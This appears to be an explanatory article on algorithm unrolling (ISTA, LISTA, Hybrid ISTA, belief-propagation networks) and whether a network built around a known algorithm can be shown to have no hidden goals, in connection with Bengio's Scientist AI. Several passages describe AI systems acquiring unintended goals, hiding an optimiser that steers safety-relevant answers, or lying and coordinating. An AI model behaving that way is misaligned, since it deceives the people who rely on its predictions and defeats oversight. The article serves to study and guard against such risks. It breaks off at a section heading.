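# Algorithm unrolling and algorithmically aligned networks: can building a network around a known procedure show that it has no goals?

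## Background: inference networks, iterative algorithms and agency

Algorithm unrolling, also known as deep unfolding, is a way of designing a neural network from a procedure that solves a problem by repeating one step. The designer turns each of a fixed number of repetitions into a layer, and training then adjusts some of the numbers inside those layers. The original procedure is the network's reference algorithm. A related approach, algorithmic alignment, shapes a network's modules to fit the sub-steps of a textbook algorithm, so that each module has something easy to learn. The term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

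Engineers adopted unrolled networks mostly for speed and accuracy in tasks such as sharpening images and configuring radio antennas. The networks also bear on the AI safety problem of how to show that a trained network has no goals of its own. An ordinary network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that no person chose. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on the method, lists the difficulty of analysing or verifying such networks among the reasons for unrolling. A network built around a known procedure comes with a statement of what it is meant to compute, which a person can compare with what it actually computes.

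### Iterative algorithms and neural networks

An iterative algorithm has a current estimate, called its state, and an update rule that turns this estimate into the next one. It also has a stopping condition, such as stopping after a fixed number of rounds or once the estimate hardly changes.

Suppose two thermometers put a patient's temperature at 38 and 39 degrees, and the aim is the value s that disagrees least with both, in the sense of minimising ½(s − 38)² + ½(s − 39)². Gradient descent, the most common method for such problems, works out the slope of this quantity at the current estimate and moves some way downhill:

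new s = s − μ(2s − 77)

Here μ is the step size. Starting from 37 with μ = 0.25, the estimates run 37.75, 38.125, 38.31, and each round halves the distance to the answer, 38.5. At 38.5 the update changes nothing, so 38.5 is a fixed point of the algorithm. Stopping after three rounds leaves an error of about 0.19 degrees. With μ = 0.5 the algorithm reaches 38.5 in one round. Shlezinger and colleagues note that settings like the step size often have no effect on the final answer if the algorithm runs until it settles, but do affect the answer when it has to stop early. Training can therefore improve an algorithm that stops early by tuning these settings.

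A layer of a neural network looks rather similar. It takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A network is a stack of such layers. Training runs the network on many examples, scores the errors with a loss function, and applies gradient descent to the weights, so the weights are now what gradient descent adjusts, as s was above. The iterative algorithm therefore optimises every time somebody wants an answer, while training optimises once, beforehand, to fix the weights. Deep unfolding combines the two. As *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) describes it, the designer lays out the algorithm's rounds in time, treats the result as a feedforward network, and trains the algorithm's parameters with standard deep learning tools.

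### The posterior, and networks that approximate it

An inference network is a trained network that maps evidence to an estimate of unknown quantities, or to probabilities over them. Diagnosing a disease from a test result is a familiar example of this kind of mapping. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but wrongly flags 9% of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy patients. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of being ill, or roughly 9%.

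That 9% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of an unknown θ once the evidence x is in. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / P(x)

where P(θ) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(x) is the total probability of seeing that evidence under every possible state of affairs. P(x) is where the cost lies. With one disease it is a sum of two terms. With 30 diseases, each present or absent, it has more than a billion terms, and every further disease doubles the number. Some models have a structure that lets one break the sum into small pieces, but many do not. A diagnostic model typically has to relate thousands of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, and *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (2020) notes that exact inference is then intractable.

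The usual solution is to do most of the computation in advance, by training a network that can then answer each query quickly. Statisticians call this amortised inference. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, used it for medical models at the London company Babylon. They sampled imaginary patients from a probabilistic model of diseases and symptoms, hid a random share of each patient's facts, and trained a network to give the probability of every fact, hidden or visible. A single network could then take any combination of findings as input.

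Such training should move the network towards the true posterior if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest only when the stated probabilities are correct. The true posterior is then the loss's unique minimiser. But only perfect convergence guarantees the posterior, as *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) explains, and real training does not converge perfectly.

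Douglas and colleagues checked the Babylon network against reference probabilities computed from 300 million samples. The best version was off by about half a percentage point on average, but its error on the worst-estimated fact for each set of findings averaged around 30 points. The researchers got better estimates by using the network's output to guide a conventional sampling algorithm, which reweights its samples according to the disease model. The guided sampler passed a 95% correlation with the reference values after 250,000 samples, while the unguided one reached 92% after 2 million.

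Inference networks have since become more general, and they differ in what they return. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) distinguishes networks that output approximate posterior distributions, networks that output single estimates, and networks that transform a distribution that is hard to sample into an easier one. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network that takes a description of the statistical model along with the data, so a new model does not require a new network. It returns a Gaussian (a bell curve), which limits how closely it can match a posterior of another shape.

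In the Babylon case, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not specify how the network computes them.

### The Scientist AI and the three pillars of agency

How a network arrives at its answers matters more when the network is powerful and people act on its predictions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed such a system, the Scientist AI, which is supposed to make predictions without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which a world model generates weighted theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to give the probability of an answer to a question. The inference machine is a neural network that approximates the posterior. The Scientist AI's uses would include scientific research and serving as a guardrail that estimates whether another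 AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The proposal rests on an account of agency with three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
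- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others, and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs all three of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would address most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence, limits affordances to reporting probabilities, and aims to have no goal-directedness. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares this ideal to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about whom it hits.

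Goal-directedness is the pillar of agency that matters most here. A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read the answers, as the 2025 proposal concedes, so its affordances never drop to zero. Goal-directedness also needs a tighter definition than the proposal gives it. Here it means selecting outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. On LawZero's account, a classifier that puts double weight on one category already has a preference. That would include a cancer screen tuned to avoid missed cases, which few people would worry about. They would have more reason to worry if the screen reported a high probability because the report would bring the patient back for more tests.

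A network trained to predict can end up doing that through imitation. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points out that people with goals wrote the text language models learn from, and that the patterns the models reproduce carry those goals along. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) is a more direct route. After training, the system still behaves as if it were being rewarded, and the rewarded behaviour may differ from what the developers intended. Bengio adds that words like "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

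The Scientist AI's design avoids training on the consequences of its predictions, but even a pure predictor has hazards. If training favoured accuracy after deployment, it would favour forecasts that make the world easier to forecast. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling, so several different answers could each turn out correct once published, and something has to determine which one the predictor gives. A predictor could also acquire goals by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network has no coherent goals and that the ideal end point of training has none either, but the difficulty is ensuring that the network does not acquire any during the optimisation in between.

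In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified. They argue formally that their training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument rests on how they represent the data and train the network, and depends little on the network's internal layout. They accept one remaining concern, that the weights could hide an optimiser that gives coherent explanations in general but steers the answers that matter for safety.

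### Checking a known algorithm instead of searching for goals

Unrolling suggests another way to check for a hidden optimiser. Searching an opaque network for goals has no obvious end, because finding none may only mean that the examiner looked in the wrong place. If the designers built the predictor to follow a known inference algorithm, an examiner could instead test whether each layer performs its assigned step. If every layer does, and nothing else in the network influences the output, then the algorithm accounts for the whole answer and leaves no other computation that could contain a goal.

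Interpretability researchers try to find an algorithm inside an ordinary trained network. They start from the finished weights, form a guess about the computation, and test it, often explaining only part of the network. A designer who builds a network around a known algorithm knows before training which layer should hold which intermediate value. But the designer has to choose an algorithm that is good enough for the job before training starts, whereas ordinary training can produce any computation that works.

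The argument for checking runs three questions together, and they can have different answers:

1. Structure: does the layout of the network match the steps of the algorithm?
2. Execution: does the network, once trained, run the algorithm?
3. Goals: does running the algorithm rule out selecting outputs for their consequences?

The thermometer example shows that a network can have the structure of an algorithm without executing it. When two rounds of gradient descent are unrolled, each layer computes a × s + b × (sum of the readings). For this to be a gradient step, a has to equal 1 − 2μ and b has to equal μ. If training can choose a and b freely in each layer, it could settle on a = 0 and b = 1 in the first layer, then a = 1 and b = −0.5 in the second. The first layer then outputs 77 and the second outputs 38.5, which is correct, and the same weights give the correct answer for any pair of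 readings. The network still has the designed layout, but 77 degrees is not a plausible estimate of a patient's temperature, and neither layer takes a gradient step for any value of μ.

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) calls this discrepancy the algorithmic alignment gap. An architecture can fit an interpretable algorithm while its trained parameters no longer implement it, because standard training does not require them to stay close to the values that did. On this account, closing the gap means controlling how the parameters change during training as well as the architecture. A network is faithful to the extent that its internal computation matches the reference algorithm, and the thermometer network shows that correct answers alone do not establish faithfulness.

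Even if a network followed its algorithm exactly, that would not settle whether it has goals. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a network that sets a base station's antennas by unrolling an algorithm that climbs towards the highest data rate. This network is harmless and legible, meaning that a person can state and test its computation step by step, but it still selects each setting because of the data rate that setting should produce. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn even their predictor, which only computes probabilities, into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back what happened.

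## Turning the iterations of an optimiser into layers

Deep unfolding began in 2010 with sparse recovery, the task of explaining a set of measurements by a small number of causes. Sparse recovery is still useful for studying what unrolled networks learn, because theorists have proved a fair amount about the weights and small cases are easy to work out by hand.

### Sparse recovery and ISTA

The unknown in sparse recovery is a list x of n numbers, most of them zero. An instrument returns a list b of m measurements, each a weighted sum of the unknowns plus some noise:

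b = Ax + noise

Each column of the matrix A describes how one unknown in x affects the measurements b. In image sharpening, an example from Shlezinger and colleagues, b is a blurred low-resolution picture. The vector x describes the sharp picture as a combination of wavelets or similar building blocks, only a few of which have much weight.

There are usually far fewer measurements than unknowns, so many different lists fit the data equally well. A popular way of choosing among them is the LASSO objective, which asks for the x that minimises

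½‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term is the squared mismatch between the actual measurements and the ones x would produce, as in the thermometer example. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute values in x, so every nonzero entry adds a penalty.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimises this objective in rounds of two steps. It first takes a gradient step on the mismatch term, which moves the estimate to

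v = x + (1/L)Aᵀ(b − Ax)

Here b − Ax is the part of the measurements that the current estimate does not account for. Multiplying it by Aᵀ (A with its rows and columns swapped) gives a score for how well each unknown's pattern matches this remainder. The step size is 1/L, where L is usually the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which measures how sharply the mismatch term can curve.

The second step deals with the penalty, which has a kink at zero and therefore no slope there. For each entry v, ISTA finds the number z that minimises ½(z − v)² + θ|z|, with θ = λ/L. If z is positive, setting the slope z − v + θ to zero gives z = v − θ, which is positive only when v is above θ. Similarly, z = v + θ when v is below −θ, and any v between −θ and θ gives z = 0. This operation is called soft thresholding, written η. It moves each entry towards zero by θ and sets entries already within θ of zero to zero.

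Multiplying out the brackets turns a whole round of ISTA into

new x = η(W1b + W2x), with W1 = Aᵀ/L, W2 = I − AᵀA/L and θ = λ/L

where I is the identity matrix. This has the form of a neural network layer, with soft thresholding as its nonlinear function. ISTA uses the same W1, W2 and θ in every round, so K rounds of it amount to K identical layers.

A case with two measurements and two unknowns illustrates the rounds. Let the columns of A be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let b be (1, 0). Since b equals the first column, the true x is (1, 0). With λ = 0.1 and L = 1.6, the threshold is 0.0625. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives (0.625, 0.375), and thresholding reduces it to (0.5625, 0.3125). The second entry should be zero, but it is positive because the second column overlaps with the first. In the next round the leftover is (0.25, −0.25), which matches the first column positively and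 the second slightly negatively, and the estimate becomes (0.65625, 0.21875). The second entry keeps falling and reaches exactly zero in the eighth round. The first settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty makes the objective lower at (0.9, 0) than at the true x.

### LISTA: learning the matrices

ISTA can take a great many rounds on real problems. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, observed that finding sparse descriptions by optimisation was often too slow for uses such as real-time pattern recognition. One alternative was to train a simple network, made of a linear map and a squashing function, to predict the answer directly. But such a network generally fails to predict sparse codes, according to a project page at NYU, where both researchers worked. Gregor and LeCun built a network with ISTA's layout and set its numbers by training. This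 network is called learned ISTA, or LISTA. They also unrolled a coordinate-descent method and reported that the trained version reached the same error with a tenth of the computation.

*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analyses a form of LISTA in which every layer has its own W1, W2 and θ. Training minimises the average squared distance between the last layer's output and the true x, over examples where the true x is known. Networks like this usually have 10 to 20 layers. On new signals of the same kind as the training data, they match ISTA's accuracy with ten to a hundred times fewer rounds.

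Gregor and LeCun say their design performs an approximate form of "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause lowers the estimates for other causes that could account for the same data. This comes from the off-diagonal weights in W2. In the example above, both are −0.375 in ISTA, so as the first entry grows, it pushes the mistaken second entry down. In LISTA, training can change the strength of every such interaction.

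Training also changes the network's target. ISTA converges to the minimiser of the LASSO objective, which is (0.9, 0) in the example, whereas LISTA's loss is lowest when the output is the true signal, (1, 0). A LISTA network that copied ISTA exactly would therefore have a higher training loss than one that recovered the true signal.

For the two-by-two example, training could find a layer that does much better than ISTA's. If W1 is A⁻¹, whose rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and W2 and θ are both zero, a single layer outputs (1, 0). It also recovers any other x exactly if the measurements are free of noise. The layer ignores the previous estimate and has no threshold. It solves two equations in two unknowns directly, which leaves nothing to iterate.

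That shortcut doesn't work when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Suppose the example had a third unknown, with the column (0, 1). The measurements (1, 0) would still fit x = (1, 0, 0), but they would also fit (0.4, 1, −0.8) and every other point on the line through those two. No matrix can undo A, because A sends different lists to the same measurements. (1, 0, 0) is the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, and finding it requires deciding which unknowns are active. That takes a nonlinear step such as thresholding, usually repeated several times, because each provisional decision changes the leftover that the next one depends on.

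### Four degrees of learning

LISTA learns quite a lot of its algorithm, while other unrolled networks learn much less or much more. Shlezinger and colleagues sort them into four families, which ranged from 30 to about ten million learned parameters on their test problem. As the learned share grows, a reader can name fewer of the finished network's parts.

The most conservative designs learn only the solver's settings, such as its step sizes. One example is the base-station network designed to maximise the data rate. After each step towards a higher rate, a layer projects the antenna settings back into the range the hardware allows, because the analogue components can shift a signal's phase but not its strength, and total power is capped. The engineers specified all of this beforehand, and training sets only the step sizes, one for the analogue part and one for each frequency band in every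 layer. A reader can therefore name every operation in the trained network and every learned number. The layout also doesn't depend on the number of antennas, so a network trained for one array can often run on another without retraining.

LISTA belongs to the family that also learns the parameters of the objective. Its W1 and W2 absorb the measurement matrix A, and its threshold absorbs the penalty λ. A reader can still tell from a layer's threshold how large an entry must be to avoid being set to zero. Shlezinger and colleagues describe each layer as an optimisation step guided by its own objective, but add that these objectives need not be formally related to the original one. In their lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) similarly concede that a network with separate parameters in each layer can no longer be interpreted as optimising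 one fixed loss.

The layers of plain LISTA may not even be optimisation steps. The expression W1b + W2x is an ordinary gradient step on some quadratic objective only if W2 is symmetric, meaning that unknown 3 influences unknown 7 exactly as much as 7 influences 3. LISTA's training does not enforce this symmetry. If W2 is asymmetric, a reader can still identify the weighted sums and the threshold, but there may be no objective that they optimise.

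Another option is to leave the classical update alone and add a learned correction to it:

new x = T(x) + Δ(x, b)

where T is the known algorithm's step and Δ is a neural network. Shlezinger and colleagues' example is a system that divides transmission power among radio links that interfere with one another. The classical algorithm computes a weight w for each link from a short formula. The unrolled version replaces w with a·w + c, and takes a and c from two graph neural networks, which update a list of numbers for each link using messages from the links it interferes with. A reader can name the classical part and measure how far the correction moves each result. Why it moves the result that way is hidden inside Δ. Shlezinger and colleagues judge that this design largely preserves interpretability, but that has to depend on how big the corrections are. With a = 0, the classical weight drops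 out altogether and the graph networks supply everything.

The designs that depart furthest from the original algorithm keep only the flow of information between rounds and put a neural network inside each round. DeepSIC does this for a receiver that separates several users transmitting at the same time. The classical method keeps a probability for every symbol each user might have sent. In each round it subtracts the other users' likely signals from what the antennas received, then updates the probabilities using a linear model of the radio channel. DeepSIC replaces each update with a small network and drops the channel model, so it can handle channels that the linear model describes badly.

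In DeepSIC, we can identify which numbers are meant to be the probabilities for user 3 after round 2, but the small neural network that computes them is as opaque as any other. Whether those numbers match their label also depends on training. The DeepSIC paper proposes training one round at a time, with the correct symbol as the target for each round's probabilities. If the loss applied only to the final output, the intermediate numbers could stop matching their labels, as the intermediate "temperature" of 77 degrees did in the thermometer network.

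### What convergence requires of the weights

With 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, W1 has 125,000 entries and W2 has 250,000, and LISTA can learn different values for all of them in each layer. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LISTA must still retain an important part of ISTA.

Their theorem concerns a LISTA network with endlessly many layers that starts from x = 0 and whose W2 matrices stay bounded. The signals have at most s nonzero entries, where s is at least 2, no entry is larger than some bound, and there is no measurement noise. Suppose the layers' outputs converge to the true signal uniformly, so that even the worst error over all such signals shrinks to zero. Then, deeper and deeper into the network,

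W2 − (I − W1A) → 0 and θ → 0

The argument is short. Take a layer so deep that both its input and its output are very close to the true signal x. The nonzero entries already have the right signs, so all that thresholding does to them is to move each one towards zero by θ. Since b = Ax, the layer's equation for those entries becomes, almost exactly,

(I − W2 − W1A)x = −θ × (the signs of x)

The same layer has to work for the signal 2x. Doubling x doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged, because 2x has the same signs as x. The equation can hold for both signals only if both sides are close to zero, so θ has to vanish. The left side then vanishes for every sparse signal, and checking the signals with two nonzero entries shows that the whole matrix in the brackets vanishes too.

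Putting W2 = I − W1A back into the layer gives

new x = η(x + W1(b − Ax))

So a layer far enough into the network has to do roughly what a round of ISTA does. It computes the difference between the actual measurements and those the current estimate would produce, then uses that difference to correct the estimate. Training still determines W1, which turns the difference into a correction. Melnyk and Neumayer, who reprove both halves of the theorem in their notes, interpret this as a gradient step whose distance measure changes from layer to layer.

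ISTA converges even though its threshold stays constant instead of vanishing, but Melnyk and Neumayer point out that it converges to something else, the minimiser of the LASSO objective. That is why it stopped at 0.9 in the example. Getting to 1 requires phasing out the penalty, which practitioners already do by hand. They solve the problem with a large penalty, cut the penalty to, say, a tenth, and solve again starting from the previous solution.

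### How far the theorem reaches

A theorem about infinitely deep networks might have little to do with real ones, so Chen and colleagues examined the weights of a trained 16-layer LISTA. They used the sizes above, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, with a random A, no noise, and signals in which each entry had a 10% chance of being nonzero. The network did not constrain W2 to depend on W1. For each layer they computed the threshold and the size of W2 − (I − W1A), and both fell towards zero with depth.

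They also built networks that enforce the relation, which removes W2 and cuts the learned parameters from about 6 million to 2 million. These networks ended up as accurate as ordinary LISTA and gave better estimates in the middle layers, so forcing them to keep ISTA's structure did not reduce accuracy, at least on this problem.

By the standards of neural networks, this is strong evidence of retained structure, because it comes from the trained weights and not only from correct outputs. Training could have broken the relation by changing any of the 250,000 entries in each W2, and no term in the loss included it. The theorem also gives a reason to expect the pattern, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one training run.

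The result is still narrow, because the theorem does not constrain any particular layer of a finite network. In the thermometer example, the counterpart of W2 = I − W1A is that the number multiplying the old estimate must equal 1 minus twice the number multiplying the readings. Both layers of the network that passed through 77 degrees break this rule. This is possible because the network has only two layers and only its last output has to be right. Without further constraints, such as requiring each layer to make progress, a short network can pass through any intermediate estimates that lead to the right output.

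Chen and colleagues trained their networks in stages, which may also have helped produce the pattern. Melnyk and Neumayer describe this practice as adding one layer at a time, fitting the new layer first, and then adjusting all the layers together. Every layer therefore spends some time as the last one, with the true signal as its target. A network trained only on its final output from the start might show the pattern less clearly.

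The theorem's other conditions are also restrictive. It assumes zero noise, a linear instrument, a single fixed A, and an architecture that already contains the soft threshold. Photographs, for instance, are only approximately sparse. Chen and colleagues' networks still did well on them, and LISTA beat a conventional deep network, ReconNet, at all five sampling rates tested. But these results are evidence about picture quality, not about whether the weights obeyed the relation.

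Even where the relation holds, it doesn't fully identify the algorithm. The one-layer solution to the two-by-two example satisfies it exactly, because W1 is the inverse of A, which makes I − W1A zero, and W2 is also zero. The layer's threshold is zero too, so it solves the equations outright and never takes an ISTA step. The relation establishes that a layer corrects its estimate using the unexplained part of the measurements. That finding is useful and testable, but a reader still needs to inspect W1 to find out what kind of correction the layer makes.

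The same paper contains a more favourable theorem about networks with the relation built in. If the signals are sparse enough, some choice of W1 and θ makes a bound on the error shrink by a fixed factor with each layer, down to a floor that depends on the noise. ISTA is slower in general. Its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, until it has identified which entries are nonzero. Shlezinger and colleagues caution that such results show that good parameters exist but do not guarantee that training will find them.

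"Sparse enough" is also a demanding condition. In Melnyk and Neumayer's version, (2s − 1)μ must be below 1, where μ measures how much the columns of A unavoidably interfere with one another. For a matrix with 250 rows and 500 columns, μ cannot be smaller than about 0.045, which limits the guarantee to signals with at most 11 nonzero entries. The networks in Chen and colleagues' test recovered signals with about 50 nonzero entries well, although no one has proved that they should.

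This theory has also made the networks more legible. With W2 gone, designers can compute W1 from A before training, apart from a scale factor in each layer. The resulting network, analytic LISTA, learns only a step size and a threshold per layer, or 32 numbers for 16 layers. Melnyk and Neumayer report that its accuracy matches LISTA's. A design that started with millions of free weights now in effect belongs to the most conservative of the four families, in which a reader can name every part.

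### Convergence with any network inside

Since convergence forces so much structure on LISTA, it is tempting to treat a convergence proof as a certificate that a network is legible. Hybrid ISTA is a counterexample. Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid ISTA*, put a neural network of more or less any design inside every round and still proved that the algorithm converges. One round goes as follows:

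1. Take an ordinary ISTA step from x, which gives v.
2. Feed v into the free-form network, which gives u.
3. Take another ISTA step from u, which gives w.
4. Output a weighted average, αv + (1 − α)w.

The proof requires α to be large enough that any increase in the objective caused by the network stays smaller than the decrease guaranteed by the ordinary step to v. The further the network moves the estimate relative to the ordinary step, the closer α has to be to 1. If the network moves it ten times as far, α has to be at least 0.995.

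Zheng and colleagues need one further assumption, that the ratio between those two distances stays bounded. In their experiments it stayed around 1. Under this assumption, the version of Hybrid ISTA that keeps ISTA's own matrices converges to a minimum of the LASSO objective whatever the inserted network computes, and in the worst case at the same rate as ISTA. When they ran this version for 600 rounds with untrained, randomly weighted networks, the error kept falling. The guarantee is weaker for their hybrids of LISTA and its variants. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but whether the network converges depends on training.

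A proof that holds for random weights does not show what the trained weights compute. In LISTA, convergence constrains W2 because the layer has no other way of reaching the right answer. Hybrid ISTA keeps the ordinary step to ensure convergence, so the network beside it can compute almost anything. In the trained hybrids, α was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the branch containing this free-form network supplied about half of each update.

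Designers have good reason to want that branch, since two of the hybrids cut the error of the corresponding LISTA variants by roughly 8 and 18 decibels (factors of about 6 and 60 in squared error) with about 6.5% as many learned parameters. The inserted network in these tests had only 2,592 weights, shared across all 16 rounds, but the method allows much larger ones, and Zheng and colleagues tried some, including vision transformers.

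Convergence offers some assurance of a different kind. If the version with ISTA's own matrices runs until it settles, and the objective has only one minimiser, the answer is that minimiser regardless of what the free-form network computed. But unrolling is meant to stop early, and after 16 rounds the answer still depends on the free-form network's computation. Working out what that network computed is the same problem as interpreting any other trained network.

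## Networks built from belief propagation and Monte Carlo sampling

LISTA and its relatives return one best estimate of the unknowns, but a predictor like the Scientist AI has to return probabilities. Belief propagation and Monte Carlo sampling are two classical ways of computing probabilities, and researchers have built networks around both. One of these networks has a guarantee that holds whatever weights training produces, as does the strictest version of Hybrid ISTA.

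### Factor graphs and messages

Belief propagation runs on a factor graph, which writes a joint probability as a product of small functions, or factors:

P(x) = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_M) / Z

The graph links each factor to the few variables it depends on. The partition function, Z, is the sum of the product of the factors over every combination of the variables' values. If the factors are a prior and the probabilities of the evidence given the variables, Z is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which takes a lot of computation.

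Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara sit in a row in an office, and each may have a cold. Ann's cough favours a cold by 4 to 1, so the cough factor is 4 if she has a cold and 1 if she doesn't. Colds spread between neighbours, so the factor linking Ann and Ben is 3 if both or neither have a cold and 1 if only one does. An identical factor links Ben and Cara.

The algorithm passes messages along the links. A message has one number for each value of the variable involved, so here it is a pair (no cold, cold). Two equations produce all of them:

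m(i→a) = the product of m(c→i) over variable i's other factors c

m(a→i) = the sum, over the values of factor a's other variables j, of f_a × the product of m(j→a)

To send a message in belief propagation, a variable multiplies the messages it has received from everyone but the recipient. A factor multiplies its own function by the messages from its other variables, then sums over those variables. Leaving out the recipient's own message keeps information from going straight back to its source.

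The cough factor sends Ann (1, 4), and Ann passes this to the factor she shares with Ben. That factor sends Ben 3×1 + 1×4 = 7 for no cold and 1×1 + 3×4 = 13 for a cold. Ben passes on (7, 13), and the same calculation gives Cara (34, 46). There is no evidence at Cara's end, so the messages back towards Ann have equal entries and leave the odds unchanged. Multiplying each person's incoming messages and rescaling gives their belief, the algorithm's estimate of the probability that they have a cold: 80% for Ann, 65% for Ben and 57.5% for Cara. Adding up all eight combinations gives the same figures, with Z = 80.

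The beliefs are exact because this graph is a tree, with only one route between any two nodes. Each message summarises everything on the far side of its link, and no evidence is counted twice. Message passing also saves a lot of computation, since a row of 30 people needs only one message each way across 29 links instead of a sum over a billion combinations.

If the three sit at a round table instead, a third factor links Cara to Ann. The exact probabilities become 80% for Ann and 70% for the other two, but belief propagation settles on 85% and 73%. Ann's cough raises the odds for Ben, then for Cara, and is then counted again for Ann as if it were new evidence. Yang, Wang and Lan (2026), in *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*, trace such errors to the assumption that incoming messages are independent, and note that the algorithm may also oscillate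 without settling on graphs with loops. They enlarge the neighbourhood that each message accounts for. This restores exact answers once the neighbourhoods cover the loops, but the computation required grows with the size of the neighbourhoods.

Stopping early would help at the round table. With the cough factor in place from the start, two rounds of messages give 80% for Ann and about 72% for the others. The echo reaches Ann only in the third round.

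Belief propagation also gives an estimate of Z called the Bethe approximation, which uses the beliefs in place of the true probabilities. The estimate is exact on trees. In the round-table example, Z is 180 and the estimate is about 168.

### BPNN-D: a learned operator with the same fixed points

Practitioners often steady belief propagation by damping it. After computing a new message, they move only part of the way from the old one:

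new = computed + α(old − computed)

The messages here are logarithms, and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, replaced the multiplication by α with a learned operator H:

new = computed + H(old − computed)

H takes the differences for all the factor-to-variable messages together as input, so it can adjust each one based on the others. Kuck and colleagues call this design BPNN-D. It reduces to ordinary damping when H(d) = αd.

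A short proof shows that BPNN-D keeps belief propagation's fixed points. At a fixed point of BPNN-D, the new messages equal the old ones, so the equation above becomes d = H(d), where d is the old messages minus the computed ones. If zero is the only value that H leaves unchanged, d must be zero, so the old messages equal the computed ones and are a fixed point of belief propagation. Conversely, d is zero at any fixed point of belief propagation, and since H(0) = 0, that point is also a fixed point of BPNN-D.

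Training could break the condition on H, so the designer has to build it in. One way is to set H(d) = d + G(d) − G(0), where G is a network that is invertible for every choice of weights. Then H(d) = d requires G(d) = G(0), which invertibility allows only at d = 0. The two methods therefore share their fixed points for every setting of the learned weights, so an examiner needs to check the architecture but not the weights.

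This is a stronger kind of result than the LISTA theorem, which describes the deep layers of a network that already converges to the right answers. It also means that known results about belief propagation apply to BPNN-D. If the graph is a tree and BPNN-D converges, its beliefs and its value for Z are exact. For binary variables that tend to agree with their neighbours, its Bethe approximation never exceeds the true Z.

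But the guarantee does not ensure that BPNN-D settles. Kuck and colleagues state that on a tree it settles within as many rounds as the tree is high, but this cannot be right for every permitted H. With H(d) = 2d, which satisfies the condition, the message from Ann's cough moves further from the right value each round. It should be 4 to 1 in favour of a cold, but starting from even odds, it is 1 to 4 after one round and 1 to 64 after two. Even ordinary damping only approaches the right value gradually.

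The guarantee also doesn't constrain the messages before the network settles. For any nonzero difference d, H(d) can take any value except d itself, so the messages after a few rounds can be almost anything. If a BPNN-D network stops early, its answer still depends on the free-form network, as Hybrid ISTA's does after 16 rounds. If it does settle, it has the same errors as belief propagation. The round table has a single fixed point, so training could not move a settled BPNN-D from 85% to the correct 80% for Ann. The factor graph is taken as given, even if its factors encode a preferred outcome.

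Kuck and colleagues tested BPNN-D on Ising models, a standard example from physics. Each model was a 10 by 10 grid of variables, each either +1 or −1, with its own bias and a tendency to match its neighbours. After training on 50 random models, BPNN-D converged on all 50 held-out models, while belief propagation failed to converge within 200 rounds on 6 of them. BPNN-D's median speed-up over belief propagation was 1.7 times. On the 44 models where both converged, the root-mean-square error in ln Z was 0.97 for BPNN-D and 7.20 for belief propagation. An error of 7.20 means the estimate of Z is off by a factor of about 1,300.

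Because the two methods have identical fixed points, that gap can only come from their reaching different ones. On 10 of the 44 models, BPNN-D reached a fixed point whose estimate of ln Z was higher, and therefore better, by between 3 and 22. Belief propagation's estimate was never better by more than 1.7. The guarantee limits BPNN-D to belief propagation's fixed points, but when there are several, the learned operator's weights help determine which one it reaches, so they can affect the final answer even when the method converges.

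### BPNN-B: giving up the bound

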